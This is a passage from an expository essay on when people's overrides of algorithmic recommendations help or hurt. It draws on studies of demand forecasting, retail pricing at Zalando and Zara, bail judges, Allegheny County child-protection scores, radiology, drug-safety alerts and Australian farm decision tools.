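or 8.6 percentage points. Even if the estimate came out at exactly 10 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −7 to +27. With 20 such doctors pooled together, it would run from about 6 to 14. A hospital can therefore learn whether its doctors' overrides help on average long before it can judge any one doctor.

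Ranking the doctors would be risky. If all 20 were equally good, luck alone would typically put the best at about +26 points and the worst at about −6. Statisticians correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the group average. The fraction of a doctor's apparent difference from the average that they keep is

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the real differences between doctors and $s$ is the standard error of one doctor's estimate. If $\sigma$ is 5 points and $s$ is 8.6, $w$ is about 0.25, and the top doctor's +26 shrinks to +14.

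A hospital can check whether any of the differences between doctors are real by testing whether those who did well in earlier cases also do well in later ones. In the bail data, the correlation between judges' earlier and later performance was 0.64 after allowing for noise, so luck does not explain all the variation.

Individual growers are even harder to assess. Someone who sets rates for ten fields and overrides three of them each year makes only 30 overrides in a decade, while prices, crop varieties and the software all change. Pooling overrides that different growers made for the same reason is more practical. If fifty growers each left strips at the recommended rate in their flood-prone corners, together they would learn more about that kind of override in a few wet and dry springs than any one of them could in a career.

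## Overrides in forecasting, retail and pricing

Companies that forecast demand have far more overrides to pool than growers do, because they forecast hundreds of products every week or month. In 2009 Fildes and colleagues reported on more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. At each company, software extrapolated past sales, and then staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met to decide whether to adjust the forecast. They could allow for promotions and customers' plans, which were not in the software's calculations. On average, their adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies.

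In an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues separated upward from downward adjustments. The errors below are percentages of actual sales.

| Company and adjustment | Average error: software | Average error: planners | Median error: software | Median error: planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increases | 29.1 | 39.6 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
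| Manufacturers, cuts | 46.9 | 26.6 | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| Retailer, increases | 32.1 | 64.9 | 21.2 | 43.2 |
| Retailer, cuts | 40.9 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 20.9 |

Cuts to forecasts reduced the error everywhere, while increases raised the average error. At the manufacturers, though, the median error fell slightly after increases, so a minority of very bad increases probably drove up the average. Percentage errors also exaggerate the damage from increases. If a shop sells 100 units, a forecast of 300 is wrong by 200 per cent, but a forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100 per cent.

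### Why cuts helped more than increases

If the software's forecast needs a correction of $a$ units and the planners change it by $d$, they reduce the error only when

$$0 < \frac{d}{a} < 2.$$

Adjustments make a forecast worse if they move it in the wrong direction or more than twice as far as necessary. Of the manufacturers' increases, 34 per cent went in the wrong direction and another 32 per cent overshot by this much. For cuts, the figures were 28 and 25 per cent. Planners also had bigger errors to correct when they made cuts. The software's forecasts in those cases had averaged 38 per cent above sales, and the cuts reduced this to about 5 per cent. The forecasts that planners raised had been only about 6 per cent too low on average and ended up about 30 per cent too high.

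Fildes and colleagues checked whether planners had only expected the effect of a promotion a month too early. If so, an increase that followed a wrong adjustment should usually have been right, but 43 per cent of those increases were also in the wrong direction.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. Some colleagues may also gain by exaggerating. Strategic Finance's *demand forecasts in organizational planning* describes a company whose products shared scarce ingredients, so sales managers had a reason to inflate their forecasts. In the experiments in *Use and misuse of information* (2016), by contrast, forecasters underestimated the effect of promotions. They knew the average effect of past promotions, but other details distracted them. Optimism in companies may therefore come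 as much from the organisation as from the planners.

Planners got the direction right more often when they made large adjustments. At the manufacturers, 74 per cent of the larger increases were in the right direction, compared with 55 per cent of the smaller ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if those changes go wrong. Some of the small changes seemed meant mainly to show that the planners were doing their job. This habit took up a lot of staff time, with review meetings at the pharmaceutical company using about 80 hours a month.

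Fildes and Goodwin also calculate that if the manufacturers had banned planners from raising forecasts, the average improvement from adjustments would have been over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. The 2006 figures suggest that 20 points is the average for cuts alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners adjusted, the improvement would have been about 9 points. That is still a large gain, but a ban would also stop managers from raising a forecast when they have good reason to, such as a festival that will increase demand for umbrellas.

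Fildes and colleagues' 2025 reanalysis of about 147,000 forecasts confirmed that increases were more likely to do harm and that large cuts were especially helpful. It found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. Fildes and Goodwin mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an adjustment. Such an error is no reason to change the next forecast if it was due to chance.

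This is the strongest evidence here against assuming that an override contains private information. But it concerns typical adjustments, and rare ones like the umbrella order can still outweigh them. Firms may be able to limit the damage without banning adjustments, because a statistical correction for planners' biases improved the adjusted forecasts.

### When a less accurate forecast earns more

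The retailer's planners doubled the average error when they increased forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, rather than the most likely sales. A planner might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 so that shops wouldn't run out. The error figures therefore measured how well the planners predicted sales, which they often weren't trying to do. But the planners had never told other managers what their "forecasts" meant, or worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

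Holding extra stock can be sensible. Suppose a shop loses $c_u$ in profit for each unit it is short and $c_o$ for each unit left over. If demand is $D$, the most profitable stock level $q$ satisfies

$$P(D \le q) = \frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}.$$

If a shop loses £40 in profit for each car part it is short and £5 for each one left over, it should stock enough to meet demand 89 per cent of the time. Suppose the software forecasts demand of 6, a merchant raises this to 16, and customers want 10. Stocking 6 would leave the shop 4 parts short and cost £160, while stocking 16 would leave 6 parts over and cost £30. The override saves the shop £130 even though it makes the forecast less accurate.

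### Two experiments with spare parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how overrides affected profit at a car-parts retailer. Software identified parts to remove from particular stores, and merchants could keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the software in a random 15 per cent of the stores and the merchant in the other 85 per cent. Overrides reduced profit by 5.77 per cent overall. They raised profit for parts in their growth stage but reduced it for mature and declining parts.

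The overall loss was only marginally significant in some of the robustness checks, while the gain on growing parts was clear in all of them. The pattern remained when the researchers left out parts that customers might buy together. Merchants might have had a good reason to keep such a part, even if it was unprofitable, because it could bring in customers who also bought other things.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) got the opposite overall result in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. Letting merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92 per cent on average compared with full automation.

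| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | Whether a store kept a part | The demand forecast |
| What the retailer assigned to each method | Stores, separately for each part | Products |
| Effect of overrides on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Effect on growth-stage products | Higher profit | Higher profit, by more than for established products |

There is some reason to let people change a system's inputs but not its decisions. A merchant may know that demand for a part is about to rise without being good at working out how many each store should hold, which the algorithm can do. But the experiments don't settle whether firms should adopt this rule, because they differed in software and products as well as in the kind of override. The first tested only decisions to keep parts that the software would have removed, so it couldn't show whether merchants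 were good at spotting parts to add or remove. To isolate the effect of changing inputs, a retailer would have to assign similar products at random to both kinds of override.

The second experiment also provides better evidence of useful knowledge than the demand-planning studies do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and $\eta$ the merchant's change. The variance of the error after the change is

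$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon+\eta)=\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)+\operatorname{var}(\eta)+2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta).$$

Every change adds some noise, $\operatorname{var}(\eta)$. The merchant reduces the total only by lowering forecasts that are too high and raising those that are too low often enough for the last term to outweigh that noise. A merchant can therefore have real knowledge and still make forecasts worse. Kesavan and colleagues found that the changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. The merchants barely changed the average forecast, so they weren't simply correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. They may have had private information, or they may have read the sales history better than the algorithm did.

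The merchants' overrides raised profit more on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, but they didn't measurably improve forecast accuracy for either group. A firm that judged the merchants by accuracy alone would have missed the difference in profit.

### Discounts at Zalando and Zara

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets each product's discount separately in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can choose a deeper discount, but it must be the same in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked some of these overrides at random.

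For the first experiment, the researchers compared the profit margins that Zalando's models predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. They ranked the overrides by this difference and tested only the bottom half, which covered about 33,000 products. The experiment lasted 15 days, and the managers didn't know about it. Blocking their discounts raised prices by about 30 per cent, cut revenue by 60 per cent and increased profit by 237 per cent. The profit increase is so large partly because profit was low to begin with. When the researchers split these products into two groups by predicted quality, one group was losing money with the discounts.

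The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time the researchers blocked all overrides in the treatment group. Among products that managers had tried to discount further, revenue fell by 38 per cent and profit didn't change significantly. However, blocking the half of the overrides with the better predictions reduced profit, while blocking the rest appeared to increase it, though that increase could have been due to chance.

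Zalando limits how far its algorithm can change a price in a week and how large a discount it can give. This is why a manager's price could score better in Zalando's models than the price the algorithm chose. Huelden and colleagues think that good overrides helped by going beyond these limits. If so, some managers helped more because they were allowed to act on the forecast than because they had information it lacked.

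Using such predictions to block overrides has the same weakness. If a manager learns that a style of boot has just gone out of fashion, the forecast will still predict healthy sales near full price, so the manager's discount will look like a mistake and the filter may block it. The filter did well on average, but it is least reliable for broken-leg cues like this one, where the manager knows a decisive fact that the model lacks.

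The short trials may also have missed later effects. Fashion items lose value as the season ends, so a higher profit over two weeks may leave more stock to sell at a discount later. People can also be slow to use new authority. In a field experiment at a pharmacy chain, *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* found that local managers began setting their own prices only after two months.

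In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied why managers at the fashion retailer Zara rejected recommended prices in end-of-season sales. The recommendations had raised revenue by almost 6 per cent in a 2008 pilot, but managers often ignored them after Zara introduced the system more widely in 2010. Before then, managers had set prices largely by how many weeks the remaining stock would take to sell, and many kept doing so.

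That habit can cost money. Suppose a shop has 100 dresses left and can sell 60 of them at €20 or all of them at €10. The lower price clears the rack but brings in €1,000 instead of €1,200. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week of stock made managers 2.3 per cent more likely to depart from the recommendation. They also departed from it more often when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers with more prices to set showed a weak tendency to follow it more often.

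Zara first showed managers the revenue measure that the system was maximising, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good. With both changes, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4 per cent. This suggests that many of their overrides had come from looking at the wrong number rather than from knowledge of local customers. But the study examined when managers departed from recommendations and did not estimate what each departure cost, so some departures may still have been right.

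### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters get the prompt feedback that most of these managers lack. They learn within a day whether it rained, and weather services have scored them against computer models for decades. In 2014 David Novak and colleagues reported that, over about twenty years, forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center had improved on the two main American models by 20 to 40 per cent when predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. They improved on the European model, which was better than the American ones, by only 5 to 15 per cent. When they changed the computer's temperature forecast by 8 degrees Fahrenheit or more, they generally improved it a lot, much as demand planners did best with large adjustments.

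Even these forecasters couldn't beat the best automated guidance, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases. People who have regularly improved on one model may therefore not improve on its replacement.

AI models have since raised the standard further. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and reported improvements of up to 20 per cent on some measures. In preliminary scores for the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters could consult it. One season has too few storms to show that the model is reliably better. But if the result holds up, forecasters would have done better on average by copying the model's track than by weighing it against other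 guidance. They would still have had to decide whom to warn, because that depends on more than the storm's track.

### Where overrides helped

Practitioners improved on the software most where it had little history to learn from. Merchants raised profit on growth-stage parts in both spare-parts experiments. In the second, they cut the forecast's mean squared error by about 60 per cent for growing products and hardly changed it for established ones. But growing products made up only 3 per cent of the range, so they can't have been the only source of the gain.

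The effect of overrides also depended on how much money a product made. Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into tenths by their gross profit the year before. Overrides clearly raised profit in the top three tenths and made little difference or did slight harm in the rest. Kesavan and colleagues calculated that allowing overrides only in those three tenths would have increased the total gain by about 7 per cent, though a retailer would need to test that cut-off on new data.

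One possible reason is that merchants tried harder when more money was involved. They changed the forecasts for about four-fifths of both high-earning and low-earning established products, but the average change was larger for the high earners, at 17 per cent compared with 13. Their changes improved forecast accuracy only for the high-earning products.

Large changes were usually better than small ones in demand planning, but size alone is a poor guide to which ones help. Zalando's managers made some very large price cuts that lost money, and the retailer's planners made large increases that were useless as sales forecasts. A firm knows a product's age and earnings before anyone overrides the system, so it can begin by allowing overrides on new and high-earning products. It would need to repeat the test whenever the software improves, since the new version may already account for what the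 merchants used to add.

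## Overrides in courts, child protection and medicine

Courts, child-protection agencies and hospitals can seldom block overrides at random and compare the results, as a retailer can with its managers' discounts and the resulting profits, because the people affected could lose their freedom, their children or their lives. Researchers in these fields have mostly had to learn from existing working arrangements and, in one case, from a software fault.

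### Bail judges in one American city

Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report that gave each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The software calculated them by adding up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention only when the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16 per cent of cases. Judges released 54 per cent of those defendants anyway, and detained 12 per cent of the people the software recommended releasing. They therefore made roughly 9 lenient and 10 harsh overrides per 100 defendants.

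Because judges were assigned almost at random, Angelova and colleagues could compare the misconduct rate among defendants each judge released with the algorithm's rate at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The researchers calculate that automating the decisions would prevent about 300 offences a year without jailing more people. The 90 per cent is a share of judges rather than of overrides, so a judge in that group may have made many good overrides and even more bad ones.

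The researchers also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct, or about 13.2 people for every 100 defendants. If everyone had been released, an estimated 14.7 would have. The 17 people detained would therefore have added only 1.5 cases, a rate of about 9 per cent, so they were apparently safer than the people released, which helps explain how judges could do worse than chance. This result is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 14.7 has a standard error of 1, and moving it two standard errors either way puts the rate among detained people anywhere from zero to about 20 per cent.

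Most judges still did worse than the algorithm under several checks. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse. When they extended the data only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that point, assumed the outcomes most favourable to the judges, the figure was still 87 per cent. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have outperformed 95 per cent of them.

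The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues count a decision made for any other reason as a bad prediction. They found similar results when they divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, which makes other motives a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, which the study measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would have behaved equally well. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and those who were more accurate than the algorithm were more likely to be among them. Even they did not close the gap completely.

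### What separated the better judges

Angelova and colleagues describe their evidence on this question as suggestive. They couldn't reliably identify the best 10 per cent of judges, so they divided the judges into two broader groups. They classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90 per cent probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. Even a judge with an 85 per cent chance of being worse than the algorithm would have counted as high-skill. The high-skill group still had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points above it. Luck may account for part of this difference, since the researchers used the same results to form the groups and to compare them.

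High-skill and low-skill judges used the facts in the algorithm in almost the same way. They overrode it about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used other information. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, which did predict misconduct. They also demanded cash bail about 10 percentage points more often, although the report contained no information about what a defendant could afford. High-skill judges more often attached conditions such as drug treatment or supervision.

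Low-skill judges also seemed to overreact to vivid events. Their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on bail. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

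The researchers also asked 28 of the judges what mattered to them when they set cash bail. The high-skill judges said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and money, but these differences were only about twice their standard errors. Of eight characteristics, including experience and political party, only a past career in law enforcement was clearly related to skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. With eight independent comparisons, however, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

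Most of the low-skill judges' poor performance remains unexplained. The researchers built a model that imitated these judges, using both the algorithm's inputs and the other information in the reports. The model did only 1 percentage point worse than the algorithm, while the judges did 3.5 points worse. The remaining 2.5 points may come from inconsistency, as with the clinicians who did worse than formulas imitating them, or the judges may have responded to something nobody recorded.

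Judges may also follow recommendations because they want to avoid blame, as Albright's results suggested, and elections seem to have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny therefore made them follow the algorithm more often, but it did not noticeably improve their decisions, since misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

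### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania receives about 15,000 calls a year to its child-maltreatment hotline, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call workers decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that used records from welfare, health and criminal justice agencies to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score reflected the risk that a child would later be the subject of another call or have to leave home. If the risk of leaving home scored 18 or more, the tool flagged the case, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

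The county later discovered that the tool's database queries had sometimes returned zeros in place of a family's real history. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. No agency could ethically display false scores on purpose, so the fault created a rare natural experiment. If workers had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often, even when the correct scores differed.

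Workers did not rely on the displayed score alone. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose score was too low, and about 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the investigations in the cases with low scores led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15 per cent in the others.

Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They overrode 34 per cent of all the flags they saw and 43 per cent of those the tool had shown by mistake. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the data in a paper also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and counted only 41 mistaken flags, so the difference of 9 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

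The later analysis was also less favourable about how workers handled those flags. Among cases with similar correct scores, workers seemed to investigate more often when a flag appeared by mistake than when there was no flag, and the extra investigations seemed less likely to be needed. This is compatible with the earlier result, because workers may trust a mistaken flag less than a correct one and still give it too much weight. With 41 cases, neither pattern is well established.

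The fault was not random, since the researchers could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about a case, but nobody could reproduce it to find out exactly how it worked. A family with a long history had more information for the tool to lose, so the cases with scores that were too low may have been unusually dangerous. The results fit this explanation. Among cases with similar correct scores, the odds that a worker would investigate were 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right, and the odds that an investigation would lead to services or a reopened case were 2.8 times as high. A lower score is very unlikely to have made workers more worried, so they must have used other information, such as what the caller told them.

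In these studies, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the tool should have calculated, whether or not the correctly calculated score was accurate for the child. Workers could look up the records the tool had misread. Many had learned to do this before the tool existed, and newer staff might lack the skill. The studies are therefore good evidence that experienced people can catch corrupted data if they have access to the records and time to look, but weaker evidence that people can improve on a tool that is working properly.

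The workers caught the errors while still making use of the tool. After it was introduced, the share of cases they investigated rose from 65 to 77 per cent among those that deserved a flag and fell from 61 to 49 per cent among the rest. The share of investigations that led to services rose from 14 to 17 per cent. But the county learned the outcome of a case only if it investigated, so these figures don't show how many children it missed.

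The workers' discretion also kept the racial gap in investigation rates smaller than the tool alone would have made it. If the county had investigated the same number of cases but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66 per cent of cases involving Black children and 51 per cent of other cases. The workers investigated 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 percentage points, the same as before the county adopted the tool. These percentages are not adjusted for the danger each child faced, so they can't show which gap was fairer.

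### Radiologists and AI predictions

A radiologist may know a patient's symptoms and medical history, while an AI system has only the image. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists received AI predictions and whether they received this contextual information. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. Angelova and colleagues interpret the experiment slightly differently, as showing that AI predictions helped only when radiologists also had the context.

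Agarwal and colleagues blame two mistakes for the disappointing effect of the predictions. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own information. The correct way to combine the two is

$$\frac{P(D\mid h,a)}{P(\text{not }D\mid h,a)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(h\mid D)}{P(h\mid \text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(a\mid h,D)}{P(a\mid h,\text{not }D)},$$

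where $D$ is the disease, $h$ is what the radiologist knows and $a$ is the AI's prediction. The last ratio measures how much the prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows.

If 10 per cent of similar patients have pneumonia, the starting odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, which raises the probability to 40 per cent. The AI then reports pneumonia, which it also does six times as often for patients who have it as for those who don't. If the AI has only reacted to the same shadow, its report adds nothing and the probability stays at 40 per cent. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence would multiply the odds by six again and wrongly get 80 per cent. If the AI has instead detected something new that justifies another factor of six, 80 per cent is correct, and a radiologist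 who trusts the AI too little might multiply by only two and get 57 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI working alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. This would lose whatever radiologists know about the patients assigned to the AI, so a hospital would need to identify in advance which cases depend on a patient's history.

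The experiment dates from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may be more accurate than the AI it tested. But doctors won't necessarily get better at combining a prediction with their own judgement, and giving a prediction too little weight does more harm as predictions improve. In 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol argued in an editorial for a clear separation between the work of AI and the work of radiologists. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Hospitals would still have to test whether separate roles work better for their patients.

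In a field study cited by Fogliato and colleagues, Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues observed three departments of a large American hospital, where AI tools often contradicted the radiologists without giving reasons. Radiologists in only one department regularly worked out how the AI's finding related to what they had seen themselves and used it in their final judgement. Those in the other two generally left it out. Working through the disagreement takes time, but it may reveal whether the AI detected something new or responded to a shadow the radiologist had already seen. The study did not measure whose diagnoses were more accurate, so it doesn't show whether ignoring the AI harmed patients.

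### Drug-safety alerts

Doctors override software far more often when they prescribe drugs. Prescribing systems warn them about possible allergies, dangerous combinations and unsuitable doses. The best-known figures are old and may not describe current systems. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts. In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that doctors treating outpatients overrode about half of the alerts, and that 53 per cent of these overrides were appropriate.

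These averages covered kinds of alert that differed greatly. Doctors overrode about 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney overrides. Of 100 alerts of each kind, doctors would therefore have wrongly overridden about 6 allergy alerts and 69 kidney alerts, a difference that a hospital could not have detected from its override rates alone.

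Information that the doctor can get and the software lacks may explain part of the contrast. A patient's record may list an upset stomach as an allergy, or the patient may have taken the drug safely for years, and the doctor can find this out by asking. But kidney function comes from a laboratory test that the software can read at least as well as the doctor. Whether the software should block an order outright therefore depends on the kind of alert.

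In such studies, "appropriate" means that a reviewer judged the override reasonable. Many patients come to no harm after an unreasonable override, and a reasonable one can still turn out badly, so the percentage of overrides rated appropriate doesn't measure the value of overriding.

### Comparing the three fields

| | Bail | Child-protection calls | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Misconduct by released defendants, but nothing about detained ones | Results of investigations, but little about calls that workers turn down | Later tests for some diagnoses, but often nothing after an overridden alert |
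| What the practitioner may know that the system doesn't | A few details in a written report | What the caller said | Symptoms, history and the patient's own account |
| Cost of acting needlessly | Jail for someone who would have behaved well | An investigation of a safe family | Unnecessary tests or treatment, or withholding a useful drug |
| Cost of failing to act | A missed court date or a new crime | Serious injury or death of a child | A missed disease or a harmful prescription |

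The bail judges had unusually little private information. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The court could therefore have added almost everything they knew to the algorithm. A call worker who has heard the allegation, or a doctor who has examined the patient, is more likely to know something decisive, so the bail result is a poor guide to how often their overrides help. We also can't rank the three fields by skill, because the researchers measured different things. The bail study compared judges with an algorithm, the Allegheny studies tested whether call workers noticed an algorithm's errors, and the radiology experiment tested whether an algorithm's predictions helped radiologists.

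Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. This feedback could help, but judges who heard only about these defendants might become stricter, as low-skill judges apparently did after hearing about a violent crime. They would also need to hear about the many released defendants who had the same characteristics and committed no misconduct.

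How sure a practitioner should be before overriding depends on how bad each possible error would be. Suppose failing to investigate a child in danger is 20 times as bad as investigating a safe family. A worker should then investigate a low-scoring case if the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. To drop a high-scoring case, the worker should be at least 95 per cent sure the child is safe. Allegheny County's rule broadly fits this reasoning, since workers needed approval to drop a flagged case but not to investigate a low-scoring one.

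Bail law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied directs judges to release the vast majority of defendants, so an override that jails someone should need stronger grounds than one that releases someone. Yet slightly more than half of the judges' overrides jailed people whom the algorithm would have released.

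## How farmers use, rework and set aside decision tools

Many farmers have stopped using decision tools they dislike, an option not open to a bail judge, who gets the risk score regardless. In *The Cumulative Tradition of Decision Support Systems Research*, Ingram (2022) cites a review that counted at least 68 computer tools for Australian grain growers by 2012. The review found little evidence that growers were taking up the new ones, though a few tools had lasted for years. Researchers in Australia have been asking why since the 1980s, and part of their answer is that some farmers stop using a tool once they have learned what they can from it.

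### SIRATAC and the problem of implementation

One of the earliest Australian tools was SIRATAC, which the national science agency CSIRO and the New South Wales agriculture department developed for cotton in the 1970s. Growers or their scouts counted insects and the plants' buds and bolls, then sent the counts to a central computer by telephone line. The computer projected the damage and advised whether to spray, and with what. Its main benefit was delaying spraying while the cotton could still make up for insect damage.

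Growers used SIRATAC on about a quarter of the Australian cotton crop at its peak in the 1980s, but the service had closed by about 1990. Accounts of its decline usually mention that growers and their consultants had learned its spraying thresholds and could apply them without the computer. Some also disliked getting instructions from a program and would have preferred information for making their own decisions.

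SIRATAC did better than most farm decision software. McCown (2002), a CSIRO scientist, compared nine attempts to build such software, which had produced 14 products. He saw their low use as an example of what management scientists call the "problem of implementation", in which managers ignore models that experts consider useful. Some products were designed to make the whole decision and give the farmer the best answer. Farmers did not use several elaborate systems of this kind. They made more use of products that supplied one hard-to-get piece of information, or a new way of reasoning, and left the decision to them. McCown also thought the problem was harder to solve on family farms than in companies, where a manager can at least order staff to use the software.

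In *In Search of Effective Simulation-Based Intervention in Farm Management*, McCown, Hochman and Carberry offered two explanations for why farmers may not use decision tools. Arie de Geus, a former Shell manager, had never met a decision-maker willing to rely on someone else's model for actions they would have to answer for. A farmer gave the second explanation, saying that you need a doctor when you are sick, not when things are going well enough. Farmers have some problem most of the time, but rarely the one that a particular program solves, so learning to use any program may not be worth it.

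If de Geus is right, farmers will resist even good advice, so a more accurate model won't help, but if the farmer is right, they will take advice when they are in trouble or trying something new. McCown and his colleagues found farmers unusually receptive in the early 1990s, when several seasons were very dry and growing cotton without irrigation was new to the district. That fits the farmer's explanation better, although the researchers had also changed how they used their model.

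### Simulating the farmer's own paddock

The FARMSCAPE project began in 1992 in Australia's northern grain region, where rain is scarce and unreliable. The researchers had a computer model that could simulate a crop day by day from the weather, the soil and the farmer's management. In *The FARMSCAPE approach to farming systems research*, McCown, Carberry and colleagues describe how the researchers kept the software themselves and brought it to the farmer's kitchen table.

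Australian farmers typically said they didn't mind if the researchers used the model but couldn't see how it would help. So farmers and researchers began by measuring the water and nitrogen in the soil under a commercial crop. After harvest, the farmer usually wondered how the crop would have done in a different year. The researchers first simulated the season that had just ended, so the farmer could compare the result with the real crop. Most farmers wanted to discuss the model's other results only after they were satisfied with this check.

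One matching season is a weak test, because a poor model can get a single yield right by luck. But farmers could also compare the simulations with other seasons they remembered, and they knew their own paddocks well enough to notice an implausible result. They also corrected the model by describing the rules they really followed, such as when they would plant or give up on a crop, and the researchers put these into the simulation.

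The farmers then asked "what if?" questions, and the model simulated the outcomes using decades of local rainfall records. Suppose a simulation of sorghum planted in each of the past 50 years shows a loss in 20 of those years if the top 30 centimetres of soil are wet at planting, but in only 8 if the top 70 are wet. The farmer still has to judge whether 8 bad years in 50 are too many. That depends on the farm's debts and on what else the farmer could plant, which the farmer knows but the model doesn't include.

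McCown, Carberry and colleagues reported that farmers and advisers began sampling their soil much more often, and some farmers built their own sampling rigs. These changes are better evidence of influence than questionnaire answers, though they don't show that the extra sampling raised profits.

The sessions took so much of the researchers' time that they were too expensive to offer widely. Hochman, van Rees and colleagues (2009) describe a cheaper successor, Yield Prophet, in *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers*. This internet service, run with a farmers' group based at Birchip in Victoria, simulated a particular paddock using its own soil and weather data. Farmers could run it again throughout the season to see how the latest rain or more nitrogen would change the likely yield. Hochman and colleagues designed it assuming that farmers look for a good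 enough option rather than the best one, then keep checking how it is turning out.

### Learning from a tool without obeying it

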